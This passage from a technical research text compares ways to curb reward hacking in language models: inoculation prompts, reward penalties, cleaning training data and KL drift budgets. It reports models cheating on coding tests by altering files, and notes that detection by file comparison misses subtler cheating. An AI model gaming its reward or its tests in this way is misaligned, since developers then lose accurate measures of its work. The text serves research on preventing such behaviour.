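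Varying the inoculation prompt takes almost no effort, but it weakened protection in most of the experiments described earlier. Clean examples, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired with varied prompts, are a better-tested option if the developer can identify examples free of the trait.

If a developer can detect the hack, changing the reward may be simpler than protecting a prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned from data containing hacks. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task: reward penalties and removing hacks from the earlier training data. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on two other coding tests, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Every hack in this environment changed a file, so comparing files could detect it, but this test would not catch subtler forms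 of cheating.

A *drift budget* sets a limit on total change before training begins. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, minimise the task loss $\mathcal{T}$ subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr] \le \delta$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of general prompts and $\delta$ is the budget. With an ordinary penalty, a large enough reward can justify any amount of drift. A budget that the developer enforces cannot grow with the reward or the number of steps.

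For small updates, the drift is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to such changes. If $g$ is the gradient of the task loss, the direction that reduces the loss most for a given amount of drift is $-F^{-1}g$. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Yuan and colleagues tried updating only selected layers. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, several choices of layers improved scientific reasoning or translation while preserving general abilities. They did not test inoculation prompts or personas.

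For those uses, the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ would be crucial. Suppose a model initially hacks 0.1% of the time and has a budget of 0.1, counting each answer as either a hack or not. If the change is spread evenly over all prompts, hacking can rise to about 10%. If the change is confined to a tenth of the prompts, hacking can rise to about 64% on those prompts. A developer who wants to protect an inoculation prompt would therefore need separate budgets for prompts with the instruction, neutral prompts, and prompts that resemble the training context.
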